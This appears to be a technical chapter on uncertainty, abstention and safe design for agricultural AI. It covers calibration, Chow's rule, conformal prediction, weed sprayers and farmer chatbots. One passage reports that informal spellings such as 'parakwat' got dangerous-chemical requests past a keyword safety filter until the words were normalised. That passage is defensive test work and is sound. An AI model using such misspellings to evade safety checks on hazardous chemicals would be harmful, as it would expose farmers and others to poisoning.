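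The designer should instead train the model on 19 seasons, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until every season has been used for testing. The result for each season matters more than the average. If the error is 0.5 tonnes per hectare in 19 seasons and 2.5 in the other, the average is 0.6, which hides the year when trusting the forecast would have harmed a farmer most. The designer should also hold out similar extreme seasons together. Testing on the hottest season reveals little if the second hottest, which was almost identical, is still in the training data.

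The same principle applies to photographs. WeedNet was trained on field images from 2023 and tested on an independent set from 2025, so a good result could not come from near-copies taken on the same day.

The designer can also use these tests to check the detector, by comparing each held-out season's unfamiliarity score with its forecast error. A season with a large error and a low score is a failure that the detector would have missed. Twenty seasons may contain only two or three extremes. A crop model can simulate more, but the simulated crop will suffer only the kinds of damage that the model's programmers included.

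Some failures cannot be detected from the inputs. If a new strain of rust overcomes a resistant wheat variety, the weather, soil and variety name may all be familiar, and none of the detectors described here will flag the case. The forecast is wrong because the relation between the inputs and the disease has changed. The first sign will be rust in fields where the software predicted none, so somebody has to inspect a few of those fields each season.

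## Setting the threshold for abstaining

A classifier produces a confidence and a detector produces an unfamiliarity score, but someone still has to choose the value at which the software stops answering. Too lenient a threshold gives farmers wrong advice, while too strict a threshold withholds correct answers and leads farmers to stop using the software. Where to set it depends mainly on how much a wrong answer harms the farmer compared with no answer.

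### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs a potato grower $300 a hectare in wasted spray and lost crop, while abstaining costs $15 for an adviser's time and a short delay (both figures are illustrative). Let p be the probability that the software's answer is right, E the cost of an error and A the cost of abstaining, and count a right answer as costing nothing. Answering then costs (1 − p) × E on average, and abstaining costs A. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × E is less than A, which rearranges to

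p > 1 − A / E

With these costs, the confidence threshold is 1 − 15/300, or 95%. This calculation follows Chow's rule, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Chow's 1970 work.

The threshold changes with the costs. If the adviser can't come until after the next rain, abstaining may cost $60, which lowers the threshold to 80%. If there is no adviser and the farmer will guess, A is the average cost of his guess. A farmer who guesses right 70% of the time loses $90 a hectare on average, so the software should answer whenever it is more than 70% likely to be right.

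A single value of E can also mislead. Suppose the software puts the chance that a leaf is healthy at 96% and the chance that it has late blight at 4%, and untreated blight would cost the grower $1,000 a hectare. Answering "healthy" then costs $40 a hectare on average, so the software should abstain even though its confidence is above 95%. When the costs of mistakes differ this much, the designer should give each mistake its own cost and have the software compare the expected cost of every possible answer with A.

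### When the stated confidence is wrong

Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but the software has only the model's estimate. A model is calibrated if the two agree, so that 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. Suppose that only 80% of them are. Answering then costs 0.20 × $300, or $60 a hectare on average, against $15 for abstaining, but the rule still recommends answering because it uses the 95% estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* points out that any miscalibration in the model carries over to a rule based on its confidence, and that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

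To measure calibration, a designer groups test cases by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group, is the expected calibration error. If 600 photographs have an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 94%, and another 400 have an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70%, the error is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.058.

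The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, T, before the softmax. The designer chooses T using labelled cases held out of training. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which disease ranks first. For example, if two possible diseases have logits that differ by 3, the confidence is 95.3%. A T of 1.376 lowers it to 89.8%, so software with a 95% threshold would now abstain.

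That value of T comes from a study of rice photographs, *Multi-objective Big Bang Big Crunch framework*, where scaling cut the calibration error for diseases from 0.029 to 0.008. It slightly raised the error for rice varieties, from 0.009 to 0.013, although it had helped on the photographs used to choose T. A designer therefore needs to check the correction on cases that weren't used to choose T. The public dataset had no clean labels for site or season, so these results don't show whether the calibration would hold on another farm.

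A low average calibration error can hide a large error near the threshold, where it does the most harm. With a threshold of 95%, it helps to check separately what share of answers with confidence between about 93% and 97% were right.

### Error against coverage

A designer who doesn't trust the confidence as a probability can set the threshold from test results instead. This requires only that more confident answers are right more often. The designer sorts the test cases from most to least confident and, at each possible cut-off, records the coverage and the error rate among the answered cases, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) calls the selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. The table shows five points on one such curve for 1,000 photographs, each from one hectare, at the same costs as before (the error counts are illustrative).

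| Photographs answered | Wrong answers | Error among answered | Errors in the last 100 added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 1.0% | – | $7,800 |
| 700 | 9 | 1.3% | 3 | $7,200 |
| 800 | 17 | 2.1% | 8 | $8,100 |
| 900 | 40 | 4.4% | 23 | $13,500 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% | 80 | $36,000 |

Answering 700 cases costs the least. Chow's rule applies the 95% bar to each case. Using the bar to keep the average error among answered cases below 5% would lead to answering 900, at nearly twice the cost. The easy cases kept that average low even though 23 of the last 100 answers were wrong.

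Sometimes a buyer or regulator sets a limit on the error rate among answered cases. The designer then looks for the highest coverage that meets the limit, allowing for chance in the test results. Six errors in 200 answers is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* therefore compares the limit with the upper end of a confidence interval rather than the observed rate. With four errors in 200, the upper end is about 4.5%, which would pass a 5% limit.

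A plant disease classifier built to learn from very few photographs gives two points on a real curve. *Meta-Learning Guided Pruning for Few-Shot Plant Pathology on Edge Devices* (2026) describes running each photograph through the network 20 times with random parts switched off, and flagging it if the answers vary too much. This flagged 23% of predictions. Of those, 67% were wrong, compared with 4.2% of the rest, so answering everything would give an error rate of 18.6%. At $15 and $300, answering everything would cost an average of $56 a photograph, and abstaining on the flagged ones $13. But sending every photograph to the adviser would cost only $15, so even with a good flag this classifier would save the farmer about $2 a photograph. (The paper calls the result well calibrated. What it shows is that the flag separates likely errors from likely correct answers, which is useful but not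 the same thing.)

The benefit of abstaining also depends on whether a few bad cases cause most of the error. *A Case for Rejection in Low Resource ML Deployment* (White, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes an app for Indian cotton farmers that counts the pests in a photograph of a trap's contents and advises on treatment. As the number of users grew, they sent in photographs of bikes, whole cotton fields, and insects on plastic tarpaulins instead of the white paper the instructions asked for. White and colleagues calculated that discarding the 10% of images with the worst counts would have cut the average counting error by almost 66% for one season in 2020. An app in use can't do this, because it would need the true counts to find the worst images.

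Their practical rule rejects a photograph if the median confidence of its detected insects is too low. It reduced the error in every season they tested, though it did not match the ideal. A photograph with no detected insects has no median, so it needs a separate rule. An empty trap helps a farmer decide whether to spray, so the app should distinguish it from a blurred picture.

### One thousand photographs

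The same calculation can be applied to an app with a detector for unfamiliar cases. Suppose farmers send 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector accepts 95% of familiar images and 21.2% of unfamiliar ones. Shah reports the second figure for flowers after energy fine-tuning. The app answers 855 familiar photographs and 21 unfamiliar ones, 876 in all. It abstains on the other 124, 45 of them needlessly because they are familiar.

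A detector that accepts every unfamiliar image, as the softmax score did for flowers, is worse than no detector, because it lets through all 100 unfamiliar photographs and still rejects 45 good ones.

This calculation assumes that familiar images are the positive class in Shah's figure. If the positive class is unfamiliar images, the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly rejects 21.2% of familiar images.

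| Detector | Answered | Unfamiliar among them | Withheld | Familiar among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of familiar, 21.2% of unfamiliar | 876 | 21 | 124 | 45 |
| Accepts 95% of familiar, 100% of unfamiliar | 955 | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| Accepts 78.8% of familiar, 5% of unfamiliar | 714 | 5 | 286 | 191 |

Every answer to an unfamiliar photograph is wrong. If we count only those errors and the abstentions, the cut-off in the first row costs $8,160 and the one in the last row costs $5,790, even though the last rejects four times as many good photographs. Accepting 95% of familiar images is a convention for comparing detectors. A stricter cut-off is cheaper here because an error costs 20 times as much as an abstention.

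The result also depends on how many photographs are unfamiliar. If only 10 of the 1,000 were unfamiliar, the first detector would withhold about 57 photographs, about 50 of them familiar. The 21.2% figure applies to flowers. With unknown tomato diseases and the energy score that Jansi and Kavitha tested, about 74 of the original 100 unfamiliar photographs would get through.

Even in the flower example, most wrong answers come from familiar photographs. Shah's fine-tuned classifier had a balanced accuracy of 92.3% on familiar leaves. If its ordinary accuracy is similar, it misdiagnoses about 66 of the 855 familiar photographs, about three times the 21 wrong answers from unfamiliar ones. The app therefore needs a minimum confidence for the classifier's diagnoses as well as a detector for unfamiliar photographs.

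### Better detection without better abstention

A study from outside farming suggests that the best detector of unfamiliar images is not necessarily the best guide to when the classifier will be wrong. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) worked with fetal ultrasound scans. Their main classifier identified the body part in the scan, such as the brain or the femur. They also trained networks on the same images to identify the scanner model, the image type or the mother's weight group. They combined each of the four tasks with eight ways of measuring uncertainty and trained every combination five times, making 160 models.

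The networks trained to identify the scanner were the best at recognising images from other hospitals, including lower-quality scans from clinics with less advanced machines. Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to choose which scans the main classifier should skip, and measured its accuracy on the rest at every level of coverage. For this purpose, the main classifier's own uncertainty generally worked better than that of the scanner networks.

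This is probably because an unusual image can still be easy to interpret. A scan from an older machine looks different but may show the femur clearly. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a system by its detection results if it is meant to notice changes in incoming data, and by its abstention results if it is meant to refer uncertain cases to a person. For a farm adviser, this means plotting the risk–coverage curve on photographs from new farms and phones that include the crop's real diseases, regardless of the AUROC the supplier quotes.

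### Split conformal prediction

The software can return a short list of possible diagnoses instead of giving one diagnosis or none. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that a chosen share of them, often 90%, contain the true diagnosis. The split version works with any trained classifier that gives a probability for each disease.

1. Set aside 500 labelled photographs that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
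2. Run the classifier on each of them and calculate 1 minus the probability it gives to the true disease. A high score means that the truth looked unlikely to the classifier.
3. Sort the 500 scores from smallest to largest. For a 10% error target, calculate (500 + 1) × 0.90 = 450.9, round up, and take the 451st smallest. Suppose it is 0.83.
4. For a new photograph, calculate the same score for every disease and keep those that score 0.83 or less, which are the ones with a probability of at least 17%.

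If the classifier gives a tomato leaf 55% for early blight, 30% for bacterial spot, 10% for leaf mould and 5% for healthy, the set contains early blight and bacterial spot.

The method works because the score of the new photograph's true disease is equally likely to fall in any of 501 positions among the calibration scores. The set contains the true disease if that score falls in one of the lowest 451 positions, which has a probability of 451/501, or 90.02%. Using the 450th score would give 89.8%, slightly short of the target. Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", a word also used for the share of cases answered. The two are unrelated, so "capture rate" is a safer name for the probability.

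The guarantee does not depend on how good the classifier is, but a poor classifier produces larger sets. *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* notes that a set listing every class satisfies the guarantee but is not useful.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the calibration photographs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would make no statistical difference. This condition fails when the new photograph comes from a different region. If the calibration photographs come from dry Spanish greenhouses and the new one from a wet Irish field, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall in any position among the calibration scores, and the capture rate could be well below 90%.

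The set of diseases produced by conformal prediction can't contain the correct one if it isn't on the classifier's list. If 10% of photographs show unlisted diseases and the set contains the correct disease for 90% of the others, it contains the correct disease for 81% of all photographs. The set may also be small for an unlisted disease, because the classifier may be confident in one wrong answer. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't replace a detector for unfamiliar cases.

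Even with exchangeable photographs, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that a small set can miss the target noticeably. The true capture rate is typically within about 1.3 percentage points of 90% with 500 calibration photographs, but only within about 4 points with 50.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over diseases and conditions, so the method can include the correct disease for 95% of photographs of common diseases but only 40% of photographs of a rare one. Calibrating each disease separately corrects this, but it requires at least nine photographs of each disease for a 10% target and 19 for a 5% target. With fewer, the formula selects a position beyond the end of the list of scores. *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* (2023) found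 that average coverage was insufficient across different field conditions and proposed calibrating for groups of images.

### Acting on a set of diagnoses

A farmer needs to decide what to do, and several diagnoses may lead to the same action. Before the season, an agronomist can list the treatment for each disease so that the software compares treatments rather than disease names.

| Set for a tomato leaf | Treatments | Response |
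|---|---|---|
| Early blight and Septoria leaf spot | One fungicide controls both | Recommend it and name both diseases |
| Early blight and bacterial spot | Different, since a fungicide for early blight won't cure a bacterial disease | Ask a question that separates them, or refer |
| Early blight and healthy | Spray or do nothing | Ask for closer photographs of several leaves |
| Eight of the ten diseases | Several | Refer |
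| Empty | None | Abstain, because no known disease fits well |

A question is worth asking only if the farmer can answer it and the answers would lead to different treatments. If the software refers the case, it should pass on the whole set so that the adviser doesn't have to start afresh. The number of cases it can refer depends on how many advisers are available.

The error target should be based on the costs. If the software acts on every set of possible diseases and 10% of the sets omit the true disease, the average cost is up to $30 a hectare, twice the cost of abstaining. If abstaining costs $15 a hectare and a wrong action costs $300, the target has to be below 5% before acting on every set is better than referring every case. Stricter targets make the sets larger, so more of them will include diseases that need different treatments.

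Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *MRC-Net*, measured how large these sets of possible classes become. On PlantDoc, a set of field photographs with 28 classes, their classifier's first choice was right only 38.9% of the time. With a 10% error target, the sets contained the true class in 90.8% of cases and averaged 2.68 classes. Tightening the target to 5% raised the average to 3.10. Only 28.6% of the sets at the 10% target had a single class, so an app that answered only in those cases would leave most farmers without an answer. An app that compared treatments could also answer when all the classes in a larger set call for the same treatment.

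Someone else needs to check these figures, because the same paper's results for grape leaves are inconsistent. The first choice was right 98.9% of the time, and 97.3% of the sets contained a single class. Under the paper's formula, the class in a single-class set must be the first choice, so the capture rate should be at least 96.2%, but the paper reports 89.7%. Xie and colleagues also say that the accuracy on PlantDoc is too low for practical use.

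Other tools have even less supporting evidence. *PhenoIntel* (2026) is a web application for measuring plants. Its developers have not yet tested the coverage of its conformal method, though a simpler method reached 93.6% coverage against a 95% target.

### A weed sprayer on new farms

The most detailed agricultural trial concerns spraying. In *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025) used 510,600 images from farms in France and other European countries, each labelled as weed, bare ground or one of four crops. Three of the five researchers work for EXXACT Robotics, which collected the images. The team calibrated each class separately with a 10% error target and compared three rules for deciding whether to spray, based on the set of labels predicted for an image. In the first experiment, all the images came from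 the same collection and 29% contained weeds.

| Spray when | Weeds sprayed | Sprays that hit a weed | Area sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weed is anywhere in the set | 90% | 63% | 40% |
| Weed is the most likely class | 76% | 75% | 32% |
| Weed is the only class | 70% | 83% | 25% |

The guarantee applies only to the first rule, which still used 60% less herbicide than spraying the whole field. The original classifier, without conformal prediction, found 82% of weeds, and 74% of its detections were correct. The second rule missed more weeds with almost the same precision, so it offers no advantage over the original classifier. The last row shows that sets containing only "weed" were right 83% of the time, so a 90% guarantee does not mean that a single-class set is 90% likely to be right.

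Melki and colleagues then applied the calibrated system to ten new farms without retraining it. It still captured 90% of weeds on average, and they conclude that the guarantee holds as long as new farms are not too different. But three farms fell short, at 88%, 85% and 78%. On the last of these, the system missed 22% of weeds when it was meant to miss no more than 10%, and the better results on other farms would not help that farmer. On another farm the system captured 94% of weeds by spraying 69% of the area, although weeds appeared in only 24% of the images.

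These tests used stored images. The calculation treats each image as one plant that the sprayer passes once, with no drift, and Melki and colleagues leave field evaluation to future work. To use the method on a new farm, a supplier could label a few hundred local images, including enough weeds, and recalculate the thresholds without retraining the network. Until then, the 90% figure applies only to the farms that supplied the calibration images.

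## Chatbots for farmers: asking, checking and declining

Unlike an image classifier, which has to work with the photograph it receives, a chatbot can ask the farmer for a missing fact, look a product up before naming it, and answer only the part of a question for which it has evidence. None of this helps if the question has changed before it reaches the chatbot, which can easily happen when farmers speak instead of typing.

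### From a spoken question to a reply

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five trial services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Teams built them under the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), an initiative funded by the Gates Foundation. The services share a general design, which the paper explains with the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who phones to ask in Swahili when to plant.

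1. A speech recognition model turns her recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model turns the text into English.
3. The software classifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and fetches a forecast.
4. A large language model finds planting advice for beans in a collection of vetted documents and writes a reply from it. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.
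5. The software translates the reply into Swahili and reads it aloud. She hears it 5 to 8 seconds after asking.

Small error rates add up over several steps. If four steps each preserve a question's meaning 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, only about 81% of questions keep their meaning through all four.

Some of the AIEP errors were hard to foresee. Hindi speakers may pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum". The software transcribed this as "machchharon", the translation model turned that into "mosquitoes", and the search returned irrelevant documents. Paddy, or unmilled rice, can be spelled "dhaan" or "dhan" in Hindi. Two of the best translation systems available, from Google and India's Bhashini programme, sometimes translated these spellings as a word for money.

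A list of local crops would catch the paddy error, because money is not a crop, but it would miss the mosquito error, because a question about mosquitoes makes sense. The software should therefore read the subject of a risky question back to the farmer before answering.

Testing each model separately can miss such problems. One AIEP team collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and built the best speech recognition model then available for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. When the team combined it with a translation model, the results were much worse, possibly because models vary in how they write the language's accent marks. Designers should test the whole chain on recordings of farmers.

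Informal spelling and indirect wording can also get a dangerous request past a safety rule. The Bengali advisory system *KrishokTech* intercepts requests about dangerous chemicals by matching words. Its developers wrote 85 such requests with informal spellings or indirect wording, such as "parakwat" for the highly toxic herbicide paraquat. A check limited to formal English and Bengali caught one of the 85. When the software first converted the words to standard terms, it caught all 85 and flagged none of 15 harmless questions. The developers wrote both the test requests and the conversion rules, so the rules may miss spellings that farmers use but the developers did not think of.

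Even a perfect transcript lacks any details the farmer left out. *KrishokChat* (2026), a collection of Bengali test material, includes 1,000 questions from farmers, 300 of them from interviews in two districts of Bangladesh. It describes them as short, colloquial and often incomplete. Of the 200 farmers' questions about treatment used in a test of *KrishokTech*, 30 did not name a crop.

Other omissions are less obvious. Collis and colleagues struggled to write good test questions with a single correct answer, because the answer often depended on the previous crop, how much fertiliser the farmer had already used, or which products the farmer could buy. They call for models that better track which facts they have and can ask the farmer or another service for any that are missing.

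### Deciding what to ask

A question is risky if a wrong answer could do harm that the farmer can't undo, and most questions about pesticides are. For these, a designer can have the software follow six steps:

1. List the facts that the decision requires.
2. Ask for any missing fact that would change the answer.
3. Retrieve evidence for this crop, place and problem.
4. Judge whether the evidence covers the case.
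5. Check each product against the official register.
6. Answer, give only safe general steps, or decline.

An agronomist can write the list of facts once for each type of decision. For a spray, it might look like this:

| Fact | Where the software can find it without asking | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | The farmer's profile or a photograph | Whether the crop survives the product |
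| Growth stage | The sowing date and the weather since | Whether it is too early or too late to spray |
| Place | The profile or the phone's location | Which products are legal, and the forecast |
| Problem | A photograph | Whether spraying would help at all |
| Product at hand | A photograph of the label | Whether the farmer can act on the advice |
| Method | Usually nowhere | How much of the product lands on the crop |

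As with missing weather readings, the software can try each plausible value for a missing detail and ask the farmer only if the answers differ. Suppose an apple grower asks about spraying mancozeb, which needs a 77-day wait before harvest, and does not say when he will pick. On 1 May the wait would end on 17 July, before most apples are ripe, so the software can answer without asking. On 10 July the wait would end on 25 September. Only some growers will have picked by then, so the software has to ask for his harvest date.

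Farmers may give up at each question. If 5% leave at each one, 23% will have left after five questions. The software should therefore start with the question most likely to determine its response. For example, it should ask about the crop before asking four questions about the weeds, because it may have no documents on that crop.

A chatbot that stores facts about a farm can ask fewer questions. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pakistani chatbot that records the farmer's location, crop and language at the start. It didn't record the crop's growth stage, and a farm manager complained that he had to supply it. A sowing date would have let the software estimate the stage. Stored facts can become outdated, so before giving a risky answer the software should confirm that the farmer is still growing the crop recorded last season.

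Photographs can replace some questions too. If *KrishokTech*'s image classifier is confident about the crop, the software uses its answer. If the classifier rates two crops about equally likely, the farmer chooses between them, and if its confidence is low, the software asks for another photograph. Every question needs an "I don't know" option, because a farmer who doesn't know the answer will otherwise guess, and the software will treat the guess as a fact.

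### Judging whether the evidence suffices

A search nearly always returns something, so getting results doesn't show that any of them answers the question. *KrishokTech* draws on about 2,100 passages of official guidance, and in a test on 400 difficult questions it found five passages for each.

With an ordinary search, 146 of the 400 lists of passages included at least one that named another crop but not the farmer's. Adding the correct crop to the search reduced this to 121. A filter that removed passages naming only other crops brought the count to zero, but the filter and the count used the same set of crop names. When the developers inspected 30 of the filtered lists by title, four still contained passages on carrots, sweet potatoes or forest trees, none of which were among those crop names.

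Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, propose a safety procedure called AgriTune-R, which checks the evidence before the model writes anything. This is the right order, because a fluent draft can make weak evidence look better than it is. They do not say how much evidence is enough, so a designer has to decide.

For a pesticide, a reasonable criterion is that at least one current passage from a trusted source covers the product, crop, problem and method together, and that no other passage contradicts it. Two passages that each cover half of this are not enough. For example, a passage recommending a herbicide for soybean and another describing drone spraying on sesame provide no information about spraying that herbicide on sesame from a drone.

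### Checking the official register

The register check catches errors that get past the evidence check, such as a product whose approval has lapsed since the document was published. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a design for farm advice in Ghana, assigns this check to a second language model, which reviews the first model's draft. The second model is instructed to confirm that every pesticide is on the register of Ghana's environmental regulator, that the dose is safe for the crop's growth stage, and that the advice complies with regional bans, such as those protecting water supplies. If a draft fails, the second model returns an error code and instructions for rewriting it.

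One of the example error codes is for a product not approved for the crop, but the written instruction is only to check whether the product is registered. Fomesafen, which killed Wu's sesame, is a standard soybean herbicide, so a check for registration alone could have passed it. The software should look up the product, crop and method together.

An ordinary database query is better suited to checking the product register than a language model, which might misread the register or invent an entry. The query also needs to distinguish an unlisted product from a failed lookup. The software shouldn't recommend the product in either case, but it can retry a failed lookup later.

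Translation can badly garble a herbicide's name, as it did in the English coverage of Wu's case. A service that translates is safer if it leaves product names untranslated and matches products by registration number, which a farmer can photograph on the label.

Some developers instead include the register in the model's training data. Nanjing Agricultural University launched Green Shield on 25 May 2026, less than seven weeks before Wu sprayed. Xinhua (2026) calls it China's first open-source large language model for crop protection and reports that over 30 industry institutions took part. According to AgroSpectrum Asia, its training data contain more than 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and include pesticide registration data, research papers, patents and national standards.

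A model trained on registration data is likely to give better pesticide advice than one without it. But the training data is fixed at one date, and the model may still reproduce an entry incorrectly. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* warns that approvals and resistance patterns change over one to three years. The accounts of Green Shield are press reports of its developers' claims. Anyone planning to rely on the model should find out whether it checks the current register when it answers, and test it on products that are legal on one crop but deadly to another.

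### Answering in part, and declining

When the evidence covers only part of a question, the chatbot can answer that part. General advice is safe if it would be right whatever the missing fact turns out to be. For example, the chatbot can safely advise a farmer to photograph the weeds and not spray the field until someone identifies them. Suggesting "a low dose" of an unconfirmed product is unsafe because even a low dose may kill the crop.

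When a farmer asks for a treatment without naming a crop, *KrishokTech* shows a list of crops to choose from, a card of non-chemical advice and a way to contact a person. Requests about paraquat go to a farm helpline, and those about poisoning go to the emergency number. The software makes these decisions before the language model writes anything, so a persuasive draft can't override them.

After the model writes a reply, the software checks each dose against official guidance and deletes any sentence whose dose it can't support. The developers inserted 118 wrong doses into correct answers, and the check removed 114 of them. It rejected none of the 38 original answers. This is a good result for planted errors, but the errors a model makes by itself may be harder to spot.

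If the software deletes the sentence giving the dose but the reply still recommends the product, the farmer may guess the dose. On the website, a panel shows what the software removed, but a farmer who receives the reply by text message might not see it. It would be safer to withdraw the whole recommendation, or to say plainly that the dose is missing and that the farmer must confirm it before spraying.

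Li and colleagues give useful rules for partial answers. When a disease is described only in words, the software should offer several possibilities and ways to check them, not a definite diagnosis. For pesticides, it should cite the label and never recommend off-label doses or unclear mixtures.

When the software declines to answer at all, it should give its reason, tell the farmer what to avoid in the meantime and name someone who can help. Unlike a bare refusal, an explanation that the software found no evidence that the crop survives the product gives the farmer a good reason to wait.

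### The sesame question again

Wu had asked about clearing weeds and insects from sesame and had mentioned a drone. The software would still have had to ask whether his weeds were grasses, broadleaf plants or both, because only broadleaf weeds call for a herbicide that is likely to harm sesame.

If he had answered "both", the search would have been for a broadleaf herbicide that sesame survives when the spray covers the whole plant. Documents on fomesafen would have described its use on soybean, so the evidence would have been insufficient at the fourth step. If a misleading passage had got through, the register check could still have stopped it, provided that the check covered the crop as well as the product.

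The chatbot had also proposed mixing two herbicides with two insecticides. Evidence for each product alone would not show that the mixture was safe, so the software should have treated weeds and insects as separate questions.

Wu would then have received a partial answer. The software could have told him that it had found no safe way to kill broadleaf weeds in sesame from the air and that he should not try. It could have suggested a herbicide for the grasses if the register listed one for both sesame and drone spraying. It could also have given him the number of Anhui's telephone line for farmers. This would have meant one extra question for him and left part of his problem unsolved for a few days.

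Asking for a missing crop name would not have saved Wu's sesame. Checking the doses would not have saved it either, because fomesafen harms sesame even at the correct dose for soybeans. Software that asks for missing facts therefore needs a separate check for complete questions that it can't answer safely.

### Whether models ask or guess

The most direct test of whether models ask for missing information is in *MIRAGE* (2025), which draws on more than 200,000 exchanges between the public and American extension experts. The developers cut off each of 6,306 dialogues after a message from the user. The model then had to decide whether to ask for more information or respond, and write the next message. The developers compared its decision with a label based on what the user revealed later in the dialogue.

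| Model | Correct decisions | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8% | 62.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 31.3% | 37.4% |

Random guessing would get half of these decisions right, so the models did poorly. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same kind of dialogue scored 69.8%, higher than any of them. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and scores for current ones are hard to find. The table therefore can't be used to predict how a chatbot built today would do, and a designer should rerun the test on the model that will go into the product.

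The same experiment gives some support for writing down the required facts. When the classifier also received a list of the known and missing facts, its accuracy rose to 89.3%, and a fixed rule using the list reached 98.5%. The rule's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the label itself depends on whether an essential fact is missing, but it still suggests that the difficulty lies in noticing that a fact is missing. An agronomist's list specifies which facts to check for, although the software still has to recognise which ones the farmer has supplied.

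The labels may favour GPT-4o, because the developers used a language model such as GPT-4o to turn the dialogues into test cases. Many of the questions come from home gardeners, who usually lose less from a wrong answer than farmers do. Accuracy also gives equal weight to an unnecessary question, which wastes a few seconds, and a wrong guess, which can destroy a crop. A buyer should therefore ask for the two error rates separately.

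Asking for a fact does not guarantee that the model will use it. In another part of *MIRAGE*, models had to identify a plant, pest or disease from a photograph and a question. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate, at 43.9%. Supplying the place and date, which an expert would find very useful, improved its accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. A designer can test whether the software uses a fact by changing only that fact. If the software gives the same spraying advice for seedlings and mature plants when the label treats them differently, asking for the growth stage wastes the farmer's time.

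Sometimes the photograph itself is missing because an upload failed. A different paper also called *MIRAGE*, from March 2026 and not about farming, tests models by asking them questions about images without attaching any. It counts how often the reply neither mentions the missing image nor expresses uncertainty. A farm chatbot should pass the same test with questions about spotted leaves, but an ordinary software check for the image file before the model runs would be more reliable.

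Fixed rules did much better on the narrower task of detecting a missing crop. In the *KrishokTech* test, the software stopped all 30 questions that didn't name a crop and let through all 170 that did. With only 30 such questions, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The rule also can't detect a missing growth stage or product, because it checks only for the crop.

*Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes Krishi Sathi, an Indian chatbot that collects details over several turns before it searches for documents. The researchers report that it answered 97.53% of queries accurately and completed the same share. Two failures in a test of only 81 queries would give that figure. The completion rate would be good evidence that farmers tolerate questions if the users were farmers who were free to leave,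 but much weaker evidence if they were testers.

### Scores that reward saying more

Most evaluations of farm chatbots measure the answers the chatbots give, which can penalise caution. The clearest example is *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, a March 2026 study by Digital Green, a non-profit whose FarmerChat was one of the five AIEP services.

Digital Green's experts corrected chatbot answers to 11,966 questions about farming in Bihar. Researchers broke the corrected answers into 110,723 single facts, such as one fertiliser dose at one date, and trained models to list the facts relevant to each question. A second model turned the list into a friendly reply. On 1,197 test questions, the researchers measured what share of the experts' facts each model included (recall) and what share of the model's own facts matched the experts' (precision). F1 combines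 recall and precision.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini after training on expert facts | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o after training on the largest mixed dataset | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |

Training nearly doubled GPT-4o Mini's recall but lowered its precision. A fact that doesn't match the experts' facts isn't necessarily false, since they may have left it out. In 308 blind comparisons, agronomists preferred the trained version 66% of the time, so the extra facts were evidently useful.

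Llama 3 8B got one of the lowest scores in the study because it mentioned few facts, although nearly all of them matched. The researchers argue that omitting a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than including something slightly imprecise. That may be true of fertiliser, but for a herbicide on an unusual crop, one wrong fact can do more damage than ten missing ones. A reply that only asked for the growth stage would contain no facts and get a recall of zero. The instructions for extracting facts also exclude lines such as "Please consult an expert", so models trained on these facts get no examples of when to refer a farmer to an expert.

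Digital Green also checked how often the models' answers to 200 pesticide questions dangerously contradicted the experts' facts. The rate was 1.4% for the trained models, with the second model rewriting their output, and 3.2% for the untrained ones. That is about three contradictions against six, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study did not compare training with retrieving documents, so it can't show which method is safer.

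*AgroAskAI* compares its system with ChatGPT and an irrigation tool, and the comparison has a similar bias. It rates systems on topics such as livestock and soil conservation, so a system that covers more topics scores higher, whether or not the farmer asked about them.

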